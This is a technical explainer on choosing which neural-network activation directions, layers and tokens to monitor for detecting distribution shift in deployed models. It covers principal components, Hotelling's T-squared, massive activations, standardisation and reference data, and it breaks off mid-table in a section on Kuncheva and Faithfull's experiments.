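# Choosing which activation directions to monitor for distribution shift in deployed models

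## What is being monitored, and why only a few directions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In a large language model (LLM), a layer produces one activation vector for every token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. These vectors often have several thousand entries. An operator can record some of them while the model is in use. When the kind of input changes, for instance from support tickets to legal contracts, the vectors tend to change too, so a statistical test on them can detect the shift before anyone checks the model's answers. Because each vector has so many entries, a test on all of them needs a lot of data and can miss changes that a test on a few well-chosen combinations of entries would catch.

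### Directions, scores and windows

An activation vector $x$ with $D$ entries is a point in $D$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $v$ of length one in that space. The score of $x$ along $v$ is the projection $v^\top x$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A single neuron's output is the score along a direction with one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0, but most directions combine the outputs of many neurons.

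A score of 3.2 means little without a baseline. The operator therefore records activations, the reference data, under conditions they accept as normal, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores on this data. Subtracting that mean from a score and dividing by that standard deviation gives a standardised score, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as long as conditions stay the same.

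Distribution shift is a lasting difference between deployment inputs and the inputs used to produce the reference data, so one strange input is weak evidence of it. DataEval's software documentation, *Distribution Shift*, distinguishes drift detection, which tests whether a whole batch matches the reference data, from out-of-distribution detection, which scores each input on its own. A batch can pass the drift test even if it contains a few outliers. The natural unit for monitoring shift is a window, a block of consecutive observations whose scores the monitor summarises together, for example by their mean. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) likewise compares scores over whole epochs rather than point by point.

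*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for LLMs that choose among a fixed set of options. It has all of these parts except the directions. The monitor averages the final layer's activations over the input tokens and measures how far the average is from a pool of reference inputs. Other detectors run on the stream of decisions, one of them on windows of 50.

### Which changes can show in the activations

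Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct answer. DataEval distinguishes three ways in which their joint distribution can change:

- In covariate shift the inputs $P(X)$ change while the right answer to any given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. A vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images and then used in fog is the standard sort of case.
- In label shift the classes become more or less frequent, so $P(Y)$ changes, while the inputs within each class look as they did before.
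- In concept drift $P(X)$ stays the same and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. A shop alters its refund policy, and the same customer question now has a different correct answer.

An activation monitor is mainly meant to detect covariate shift. It cannot detect pure concept drift, whichever directions it monitors, because with fixed weights the same distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of activations. Detecting concept drift requires information about correct answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) gets that information for a question-answering LLM from a small number of human labels, supplemented with synthetic labels from a second model.

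Label shift falls in between, because it changes the mixture of classes, and so the overall distribution of inputs, while each input still looks normal. Saeed and colleagues found that a test on the frequencies of predicted labels detected 95–99% of the class-frequency shifts that their confidence-based and embedding-based detectors missed. However, their embedding-based detector measured distance from the reference pool, which need not grow when familiar inputs arrive in new proportions. The mean score along a direction that separates the classes would move, so their result is stronger evidence against monitoring distances than against monitoring directions.

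The model can also change while the inputs stay the same, and researchers use activation directions to track this too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Nghiem and colleagues, who measured how far a model moves along certain directions during fine-tuning (further training on new data). They built their monitor on four kinds of fine-tuning data and tested it on three others, where it separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. A model update makes input shift harder to detect because it moves the scores just as new inputs would. The operator can separate the two causes by running a fixed set of inputs through the model before and after the update. If the activations for those inputs move, the model has changed and the operator needs new reference data.

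Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds retrieval systems, tools and user feedback to the possible sources of drift. Xie would build monitoring on the observable record of prompts and responses and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, since they are specific to one model and may not be accessible. An operator who runs the model in-house can access them, but their being specific to one model is still a problem each time the model is updated.

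A shift in the activations may also be harmless. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticizes a family of detectors that work without labels because they react to a change in any feature, whether or not the classification depends on it. An activation alarm is therefore a reason to look at the inputs, but it doesn't measure lost accuracy.

### Principal components in two dimensions

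Principal component analysis, the best-known way to get directions from reference data, starts from the covariance matrix. This matrix holds the covariance of every pair of activations, with the variances on its diagonal. The covariance of two activations is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the operator first standardises each activation, the covariance matrix is the correlation matrix.

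The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions it stretches without turning. The stretch factor for each is its eigenvalue. In the reference data, scores along different components are uncorrelated, and the variance of the scores along a component equals its eigenvalue. Major components have the largest eigenvalues and minor components the smallest. A few components often account for most of the variation. In a manufacturing example in JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart*, three components account for over 94% of the variation in thirteen measurements of colour and size.

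Suppose two standardised activations have a correlation of 0.9. Plotted against each other, the reference data form a long thin ellipse along the rising diagonal. For a correlation of $\rho > 0$, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ along the rising diagonal and $1-\rho$ along the falling one (Tveten, 2019, *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*). Here they are 1.9 and 0.1, so the scores along these diagonals have standard deviations of about 1.38 and 0.32.

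If the first activation is one standard deviation above its mean and the second is one below, neither value is unusual by itself, but the point lies well outside the ellipse. Its score along the falling diagonal has size $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, which is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If both activations were instead one standard deviation above their means, the point would lie inside the ellipse, and its score along the rising diagonal would be only 1.03 standard deviations from the mean.

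To compare directions, Tveten defines the sensitivity of a component as the Hellinger distance between the distributions of its scores before and after a change. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For normally distributed scores whose mean moves by $m$ while their variance stays at $\lambda$, it is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - e^{-m^2/(8\lambda)}}.$$

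If the mean of the data moves to the first of the two points above, the minor component has a sensitivity of 0.96 and the major component has 0. If the mean moves to the second point, the major component has a sensitivity of 0.35 and the minor component has 0. Whether it is better to monitor major or minor components therefore depends on the change, and statisticians have disagreed about which are better in general.

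### False alarms and delays

*Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (Tveten and Glad, 2019) defines two measures of how well a monitor works over time, both for streams of sensor data. The false alarm probability is the chance of an alarm within a stated period when nothing has changed. The expected detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm, given that no alarm came before the change. Raising the alarm threshold lowers the false alarm probability but lengthens the delay.

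The meaning of a false alarm rate depends on the period it covers. Industrial control charts often have a false alarm rate per test, which *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) treats as equivalent to an average run length, the mean number of points up to an alarm. If the rate is 1% per window and the data are independent and unchanged, a monitor raises a false alarm once every 100 windows on average and has a 63% chance of raising at least one within 100 windows. Saeed and colleagues instead used simulation to set limits for whole streams, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raised an alarm.

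### Why fewer directions can detect more

The usual way to combine several scores into one test is Hotelling's T-squared, which *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) calls the most commonly used multivariate control chart. On principal components it has a simple form, which *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) also applies to scores from a different projection method: divide each squared score by its variance and add up the results. For a window of $N$ independent observations whose mean score along component $j$ lies $\bar{d}_j$ away from the reference mean,

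$$T^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{N\,\bar{d}_j^{\,2}}{\lambda_j}.$$

If the scores are normally distributed and there is enough reference data to estimate the means and variances accurately, $T^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom when there is no shift. Its average is then $k$, because noise in each direction adds 1 on average. Richland's *chi sq table* gives the threshold that noise alone exceeds 1% of the time as 6.635 for one direction and 135.807 for a hundred.

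A shift in the mean raises the average of $T^2$ by a fixed amount called the noncentrality. Perlman (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test*, writes it as $N\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $N$ is the number of observations, $\mu$ is the shift and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The off-diagonal observation in the two-dimensional example corresponds to a noncentrality of 20 with $N = 1$. In a window of 50 observations, a shift of only 0.63 standard deviations along one direction gives the same noncentrality.

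Suppose that a shift with noncentrality 20 lies wholly on one monitored direction. With that direction alone, the standardised window mean centres on $\sqrt{20} = 4.47$ and the threshold on the same scale is 2.58, so the test catches the shift 97% of the time. With 99 further directions that carry only noise, $T^2$ averages 120 with a standard deviation of 16.7. The threshold now lies 0.94 standard deviations above that average, and by the normal approximation the test catches the shift 17% of the time. If the windows hold 50 observations each and do not overlap, the difference in delay is also large:

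| Directions monitored | Threshold at 1% | Chance of an alarm per window | Mean delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 97% | about 50 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 75% | about 67 |
| 100 | 135.8 | 17% | about 290 |

Part of this loss comes from summing over the directions. An operator could instead test all 100 directions separately, each at a 0.01% false-alarm rate so that the total stays near 1% (the Bonferroni correction). That catches the same shift about 72% of the time, compared with 17% for the sum and 97% for testing the shifted direction alone. Separate tests do well here because the shift lies exactly on one of the directions. The sum detects a shift more often when it is spread thinly over many of them.

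*Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* (Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect more generally. It studies monitors that track the log-likelihood of each observation, which for normal data is $T^2$ up to sign and scale. It proves that for a change of fixed size the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $C/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ depends only on the size of the change. In simulations with 1 to 128 dimensions, the tests lost power steadily as $d$ grew, even when the monitor used the true distribution instead of an estimate. But the paper notes that detection can get easier if every added dimension carries further evidence of the change.

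The full covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. A layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. When variables outnumber observations, the sample covariance matrix is singular, so the ordinary $T^2$, which needs its inverse, does not exist (*Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers*, 2021). Tveten and Glad note that a test that estimates the full covariance matrix after a change cannot start until it has more new observations than there are dimensions. The link between the graphics processor and the host computer also limits how much activation data an operator can export, as Yu, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026).

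Testing a single direction helps only if the shift lies at least partly along it. In the example with 100 directions, a single direction detects the shift more often than the full sum if it carries more than about 13% of the noncentrality. A direction picked at random would carry about 1%, and the test would then catch the shift about 2% of the time, barely more often than it gives a false alarm. If the direction is at right angles to the shift, it carries none of the noncentrality and the test can't detect the shift.

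Perlman found that estimating the covariance matrix from little data favours small subsets even more. With 20 variables, 22 observations and a 5% false alarm rate, the best pair of variables beats the full test for large enough shifts once the pair carries about 0.7% of the noncentrality. He calls his evidence fragmentary, and it assumes that an oracle picks the pair. Still, no other test of the same size does at least as well as the full test against every shift and better against some. Industrial statisticians justify small subsets by assuming that changes are sparse, meaning that a fault affects only a few of the original variables. Whether shifts in a neural network's inputs are sparse in its activations is a separate empirical question.

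An operator makes these decisions in a fairly fixed order. They first choose the layer and the tokens to record, because a direction belongs to the activation space of one particular layer. They then choose the reference data, since both the principal components and the thresholds depend on them. Next, they have to state which shifts matter and which variation counts as normal, such as daily cycles, and choose directions that show those shifts more than the normal variation. They can set a threshold for a tolerable number of false alarms only after the directions are fixed. Finally, they test the monitor on deliberately shifted inputs before relying on it.

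## Deciding which activations to record

An operator has to decide what counts as one observation before computing any directions. A language model with 32 layers produces 16,000 activation vectors for a 500-token prompt, and a monitor needs only one or a few of them. The operator also has to decide whether to rescale the dimensions and which inputs to use as reference data. Mistakes here are hard to fix later, because every method of picking directions can only combine the numbers the operator recorded.

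### Which layer

In a simple feedforward network, information that one layer discards is missing from all later ones. Training pushes an image classifier to separate the classes, and traces of noise or blur can fade on the way to the output, which is a reason to record an earlier layer. But early layers also react to many surface changes that don't affect the model's answers, and a change in the inputs' subject matter may be easier to detect in a late layer.

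In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) compared layers directly, using image classifiers with ten classes. They represented a layer's response to an image as an "activation graph", which holds each input to the layer multiplied by each weight it passes through. For each class, they averaged these graphs over 1,000 training images, then measured a new image's distance from each of the ten averages. For a fully connected layer, this is a weighted distance between activation vectors, in which dimensions with larger outgoing weights count for more. To detect a shift, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten distances, with a total false alarm rate of at most 5%. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. As a baseline, they ran the same test on the classifier's ten output probabilities.

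On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tested samples of 100 images, half of the shifted images carrying added noise. At the third of six noise levels the distances revealed the shift 62% of the time and the outputs 1.5%. With the strongest blur the figures were 92% and 5%. Averaged over all datasets, shift types and strengths, the detection rate of the distances rose from 7% with 10 images to 41% with 100 and 80% with 1,000, compared with 4%, 25% and 59% for the outputs. They also moved the measurement back from the last fully connected layer, with these average detection rates:

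| Dataset | Classifier outputs | Last layer | Second from last | Third from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.1% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 46.2% | 44.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the last layer did slightly worse than the outputs, so the method helped there only at earlier layers. All three layers are late in the network, however, and the shifts all degraded or distorted the image. For label shift, Arnal and colleagues found no improvement over the outputs.

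Studies of detectors that flag single images instead of whole samples also suggest that the best layer depends on the shift. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some intermediate layers of the image classifier ResNet18 consistently beat its outputs, and that early layers look promising for covariate shift. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), earlier layers of a vision transformer were better at detecting texture photographs and deliberately corrupted images. The final layer was better at detecting objects from unfamiliar classes, and paintings and other renditions of familiar ones.

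Late layers also seem suited to detecting changes in the mix of inputs. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that for minority groups in CelebA, a set of face photographs, the second-to-last layer was much more sensitive to the shift than intermediate layers were. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, also monitored the second-to-last layer. They averaged the activation vectors of each batch of 16 images and measured the distance from this average to the training images' average. They tested 15 pairings of image types, switching from one type, such as animals, to another, such as plants, after 59 batches.

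A sequential test that corrects for repeated testing detected every change without a false alarm. It took about seven batches (about 110 images) after an abrupt switch and 18 to 20 batches (about 300 images) when the new images were introduced gradually. A simpler test without this correction detected gradual changes sooner, but on average 9% or 32% of its alarms were false, depending on the distance measure. The runs were too short to show how often the sequential test would raise a false alarm over months of use. An average can also miss a real change, because it stays the same if half of the new inputs move up along a direction and half move down by the same amount.

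In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about intermediate layers. Across seven kinds of vision model, they found that the final layer was the most reliable single layer for flagging unfamiliar images. But they passed each intermediate layer's activations through an output stage trained for the final layer. This put the intermediate layers at a disadvantage that they wouldn't have in a monitor that projects activations onto directions.

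Combining layers helped more. In one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, adding selected intermediate layers cut the share of unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepted from 46% to 29%, with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images. In another version, the share fell from 57% to 26% for images of textures but rose from 37% to 46% for one set of scene images. No subset of layers worked best on every dataset.

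The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations, is a poor guide to which layer to monitor. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found that probes on the deeper layers of vision transformers lose accuracy when the images differ from the pretraining data. Under a strong shift, probes worked best inside the feedforward network of a transformer block. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise found intermediate layers more useful as the shift grew, though after fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. But a probe may work well under shift because the shift barely changes the activations it uses, which is how *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* explains its own probes' success. The shift would be hard to detect in such a layer, even though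 the layer is good for classification.

An operator who expects both degraded inputs and new content can record two layers, one around the middle and one near the end. Monitoring both makes detection only slightly less likely. In the earlier example, splitting the 1% false alarm rate between two directions instead of monitoring one would lower the detection rate from 97% to 95%. Nearly all the evidence on layer choice comes from images, so for a language model the operator should check candidate layers on deliberately shifted prompts. If a layer's scores stay about the same when the inputs have clearly changed, that layer is unsuitable for detecting that change.

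Recording every layer avoids having to choose among them. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025) did this for a small fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer, all trained on MNIST. For each activation, they compared histograms of 500 reference values and 500 new ones, repeated this on 20 subsets and counted the activation as unchanged if it passed more than half of the tests. Inverting the images cut accuracy from around 90% to between 5% and 11%, and fewer than 1% of activations still counted as unchanged. As noise increased, accuracy and the share of unchanged activations fell together. They pooled all layers into one count, so their results don't show which layers to keep. They also warn that storing so many values could become prohibitive in large production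 systems.

### Which tokens

The operator of a language model can record the activation vector of every token, record the vector of just one token, or average the vectors. Saeed and colleagues average over all input tokens, which gives one vector per prompt regardless of length and cancels out much of the variation between individual words. Averaging also dilutes local changes. If a 20-token passage pasted into a 1,000-token prompt has scores shifted by three standard deviations, the prompt's average score shifts by only 0.06 standard deviations.

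The last input token is the other obvious candidate. In a typical language model, attention lets it draw on everything before it, and chat software often ends each prompt with the same marker, which makes the activations comparable between prompts. However, these activations mainly serve to predict the next token, so they may carry little information about parts of the prompt that don't affect how the answer begins.

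Recording activations at every token preserves local changes, but activations from the same prompt resemble each other. A window of 5,000 tokens from ten prompts can behave more like ten independent observations than 5,000. A threshold set as if the tokens were independent will then raise false alarms whenever a few unusual prompts arrive together. Long prompts also count for more than short ones. An average per prompt is the safer default for detecting a general change in the inputs, and the operator can add the largest token score in each prompt if short inserted passages matter.

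### Very large activations

In many transformers, a few tokens have activations so large that they distort any average or covariance matrix that includes them. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes these "massive activations" as rare values that appear in a small, fixed set of dimensions, often at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. They are often at least 10,000 times larger than the median activation. They act as a kind of built-in bias and depend little on the text. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once a massive activation emerges, the direction of that token's vector stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers.

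They can dominate the first principal component because they add so much variance to a single dimension. Suppose one token in every 128 has the value 1,000 in some dimension and the other tokens have values close to 0 there. The variance of that dimension is about $\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot 1000^2 \approx 7{,}750$. If the layer has 4,095 other dimensions with a variance of 1 each, this dimension accounts for 65% of the total variance. With a value of 3,000, it would account for 94%. The first principal component then points almost exactly along that dimension, and a token's score on that component mostly reflects whether it has the large value.

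*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance in the middle layers of the language models tested. An operator who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance would keep only one direction in the Qwen model, and that direction would carry very little information about the inputs. The first component's share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer.

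Averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem. If the first token has the value 1,000 and the others are near 0, the average is 10 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 2 for a prompt of 500. The leading component of the averaged vectors would then mostly track prompt length, and the monitor would raise an alarm when users started writing longer prompts on the same subjects.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. This reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at other positions. Another remedy is to drop unusually long vectors. Delisle and Tan tested this separately on Qwen Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions), using cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed only about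 0.8% of the vectors at the early and middle layers tested, and the first component then hardly distorted the measured reconstruction error.

If neither works, the operator can subtract each recorded vector's projection onto the first component before looking for other directions. None of this affects the model, since the operator edits only the recorded copy. But an input that produces many oversized vectors is unusual, so the dropped vectors in each window are worth counting.

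Not every model needs this treatment. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that outlier dimensions depend on training conditions, and that another group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers by changing the optimizer. Outliers also occur in vision models. In the image model DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that the longest vector was 57 times the median length and the first component held 96% of the variance. In a version with extra "register" tokens, which the model can use for internal bookkeeping, the longest vector was 1.7 times the median length and the first component held 4% of the variance. An operator can check for this problem in a minute by comparing the length of the longest vector with the median.

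### Whether to standardise each dimension

Principal components change when the scale of the data changes. Take two activations with variances of 100 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so that their covariance is 5. The matrices before and after standardising are

$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 5\\ 5 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now let the mean of the second activation rise by two of its own standard deviations while the first stays the same:

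| | Raw, major | Raw, minor | Standardised, major | Standardised, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0.999, 0.050) | (−0.050, 0.999) | (0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
| Variance of the scores | 100.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the total variance | 99.3% | 0.7% | 75% | 25% |
| Movement of the mean score, in standard deviations | 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 2.00 |

In the raw data, the major component is almost entirely the first activation, and an operator who monitored only that component would miss the shift. After standardising, both components mix the two activations equally, and both move with the shift. The sum of the squared movements is 5.33 in both cases, so a $T^2$ test on all components gives the same result with or without standardising. The scale matters only because the operator drops some components.

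The main argument for standardising each dimension is that its variance is a poor guide to whether it will reveal a shift. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in transformer language models, a few dimensions with high variance and means far from zero dominate cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is one of the two distance measures that Ackerman and colleagues used. The paper proposes standardising as a simple fix. It also describes an alternative from earlier work on word vectors, which is to subtract the mean and remove roughly the top 1% of principal components, or about 40 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. This is riskier for a monitor because some of those components may carry the shift.

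The drawback of standardising is that it inflates dimensions that rarely vary. If a neuron outputs 1 for one token in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is 0.01, and its standardised value is about 100 each time it fires. A layer with many such neurons gives noisy components that depend on which rare tokens happened to occur in the reference data. The operator can avoid this by leaving out nearly constant dimensions or by setting a minimum for the standard deviation they divide by.

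An operator should still remove vectors with massive activations before standardising, because they inflate the standard deviation and make shifts in ordinary tokens look small. In the example with one value of 1,000 in every 128 tokens, the dimension has a standard deviation of 88. If its values for ordinary tokens then shift by 2, the standardised values move by only 0.02. The operator should compute the means and standard deviations from the remaining vectors and reuse them for all new data. Standardising each new window by its own mean and standard deviation would erase the shift that the monitor is meant to detect.

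A poor choice of scale is easy to spot in the components. If each leading component consists almost entirely of a single dimension, the scale is probably determining the directions. If the data are standardised and those dimensions are rarely active, the pattern suggests that standardising has inflated noise.

### How much reference data, and how varied

The reference mean is an estimate, and its error adds to the noise in every window. For $n$ independent reference observations and a window of $N$, the difference between the two means has a variance of $1/n + 1/N$, in units of the score's own variance. With 5,000 reference observations and windows of 50, the reference error hardly matters. With only 50 reference observations, the variance doubles, and a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives about 7% on average. Every window is compared with the same reference mean, so the same error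 affects every comparison. Estimating the eigenvectors takes more data than estimating means.

The chi-squared study probably shows this effect. On ordinary test images with no shift, only 60% of the activations in the fully connected network counted as unchanged, compared with 74% in the convolutional network and 77% in the transformer. The test used 30 histogram bins and a threshold of 49.6, which is correct when the expected counts are exact. But Ayers and colleagues estimated the expected counts from another sample of 500 values, which doubles the average of the statistic from 29 to about 58 if all bins are well filled. An activation with widely spread values would then fail most of its tests without any shift. A separate problem, which Ayers and colleagues point out, is that even trivial differences become statistically significant when the window is large enough.

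For language models, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of independent prompts or conversations than to the number of tokens. The reference inputs should also exclude the model's training examples, since a network may respond differently to examples it has already learned. Ayers and colleagues took their reference values from a held-out validation set, which they treated as representative of the training distribution.

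How varied the reference data should be depends on which inputs the operator considers normal. Suppose that scores along a direction average −2 for English prompts and +2 for German ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each language. If the reference data contain only English, the first German prompts will be about four standard deviations from the mean and trigger an alarm. If the data contain both languages equally, the overall standard deviation is 2.24, so a shift of 2 in every prompt amounts to 0.89 standard deviations instead of 2. Broad reference data prevent alarms about variation the operator accepts, but they make real shifts of a similar size harder to detect. If the groups are known in advance, using a separate reference mean for each avoids most of this loss of sensitivity.

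An operator can check whether the reference data are adequate by holding out some of the data, running the monitor on them and counting the alarms. Holding out whole days or whole customers works better than holding out randomly chosen prompts. A random split puts the same days and customers on both sides, so the monitor looks well calibrated even if it would raise an alarm every weekend.

### Monitoring through a separate model

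The recorded activations can come from a model other than the deployed one. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) passes incoming images through DINOv3, a pretrained vision model with fixed weights, while another model learns from the same stream. It compares each new batch with a buffer of recent images, using a similarity measure based on how the features vary together. It keeps a running sum of drops in similarity and triggers an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

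The tests used streams built from six image datasets, in which the classes or the visual conditions changed at known points. When the classes were clearly distinct, even the smallest version of DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, detected the changes precisely. On CORe50, where the objects stay the same and the conditions change gradually, only the version with 6.7 billion parameters avoided all delays and missed changes. A buffer of 64 images gave much worse results than one of 512 or 1,024. These were changes between prepared tasks, which are probably easier to detect than the slow changes of a real deployment.

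A separate model can also be a small one built to detect drift. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, trained a small network on labelled radio signal data, discarded its lower layers and ran statistical tests on the upper layers' outputs. They report better results than ten standard drift detectors on two wireless tasks, one involving the change in signal strength between winter and spring.

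A fixed separate model's directions and thresholds remain valid when the operator updates the deployed model. It also works where the operator cannot access the deployed model's activations. However, it requires additional computation, which Yuan and colleagues name as a limitation for small devices and real-time systems, and its activations are less closely related to the deployed model's behavior. A general vision model may respond strongly to a new background that the deployed classifier ignores, or barely respond to a small change in a texture that the classifier relies on.

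## High-variance or low-variance principal components

A layer with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 principal components, so an operator who can monitor only ten must choose which ones. People who use principal component analysis (PCA) to compress data keep the high-variance components, because a few of these reproduce most of the variation. Some researchers do the same to detect change. Others keep the low-variance components, reasoning that a shift is easier to notice where activations normally vary little.

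Suppose that a shift moves the mean score along component $j$ by $m_j$ and leaves all variances and correlations as they were. For normally distributed data, the Hellinger distance between the whole distributions before and after the shift is then

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{8}\sum_j \frac{m_j^2}{\lambda_j}\Big)},$$

which Goldenberg and Webb (2020), in *PCA-based drift and shift quantification framework for multidimensional data*, use to generate test data with a known amount of drift. Each component contributes its squared movement divided by its variance. Dividing by the variance favours the minor components, but a shift may also move the major components much further. The choice therefore depends on how the expected shifts spread their movement over the components.

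### The case for major components

Qahtan, Alharbi and colleagues (2015), in *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams*, keep the major components. Their argument starts from the difficulty of estimating a distribution over many variables. A monitor that compares the distributions of recent and reference data has to estimate both, and most methods for this handle one variable at a time. With ten bins per variable, a histogram of ten variables has ten billion cells, and almost all of them would be empty.

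PCA replaces this problem with a few one-dimensional ones. Each component gives a stream of scores uncorrelated with the others, and a few major components can represent the whole dataset because they account for most of its variation.

Qahtan and colleagues then estimate the distribution of the scores in a reference window and a recent window, and compute a change score from the difference. They apply the Page–Hinkley test to these change scores. The test keeps a running sum of each change score's deviation from the average so far, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest value. This leaves the user few parameters to set by hand.

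On synthetic and real data, the method was more accurate than two baseline methods and needed less computation. These results support the method as a whole more than its choice of components, because the method also has its own density estimator, measures of difference and alarm rule.

The way neural networks use activations is another reason to monitor the high-variance components. The next layer multiplies the activations by fixed weights, so its response depends on how far they move in absolute terms. If the scores along a direction have a standard deviation of 0.001, a movement of 0.01 is ten standard deviations but may not change the model's answers.

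### The case for minor components

At first, Kuncheva and Faithfull also expected the major components to be better, but a pilot experiment showed the opposite. *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabelled Streaming Data* (2012) reports this result without giving figures.

*PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data* (2014) presents a hypothesis about changes that are "blind" to the distribution of the data and to its classes, such as a broken sensor that outputs random noise or two signals that leak into each other. Because a blind change is unrelated to the directions in which the data normally vary, it tends to move the minor components about as far as the major ones. The same distance is many more standard deviations along a minor component.

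They prove this for two normally distributed components with standard deviations $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$. If the mean shifts and every direction is equally likely, the major component is the more sensitive one with probability

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1},$$

which is always below one half. For two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviations are 1.34 and 0.45 and the probability is 20%. If one standard deviation is a hundred times the other, it is 0.6%. The minor component is also more sensitive if the data rotate by any angle that is not a multiple of 90°, or if both standard deviations change by the same absolute amount.

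Tveten objects that these proofs describe the change in terms of the components, while an operator wants to know about changes in the original variables. Adding the same amount to a large spread and a small one obviously alters the small one proportionally more, but this doesn't tell the operator which events would have that effect.

The assumption that shifts are equally likely in every direction matters just as much. Suppose instead that shifts tend to follow the data's normal variation, so that a component with a hundred times the variance also has a hundred times the expected squared movement. The ratio $m_j^2/\lambda_j$ then has the same expected value for every component, and the minor components have no advantage. They are better to monitor on average only if shifts are less concentrated on the major components than normal variation is.

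Kuncheva and Faithfull also argue that dropping the major components need not discard the information useful for classification. PCA ignores the class labels, so a component with little variance may still separate the classes well.

### Kuncheva and Faithfull's experiments

The 2014 paper used 35 datasets with between 4 and 60 features, such as medical measurements, sonar readings and descriptions of handwritten digits. Kuncheva and Faithfull fitted PCA to a reference window of 50 examples, discarded the leading components that together explained a fixed share of the variance, and kept the rest. To simulate a fault in a second window, they either shuffled the values of several features among the examples, as if some sensors gave random readings within their normal range, or swapped whole features with each other.

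To score a window, they divided the reference examples into three clusters and averaged the squared distance from each new example to the nearest cluster centre, scaled by the spread within clusters. They then swapped the reference and new windows, repeated the calculation and took the larger result. This score separated faulty windows from normal ones significantly better when they discarded 90% or 95% of the variance than when they used the original features.

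The detector did significantly worse on the full set of principal components than on the original features. This is odd because rotating the axes shouldn't change the clusters or the distances. Kuncheva and Faithfull suggest that PCA degrades the clustering. Whatever the cause, it may have affected their other comparisons too.

They also trained a classifier on the reference window and correlated its accuracy on later windows with the change score. A useful score rises as accuracy falls, so the correlation should be strongly negative. With 95% of the variance discarded, the results across the 35 datasets were as follows:

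| Fault | Minor components significantly better | No significant difference | Original features significantly better |
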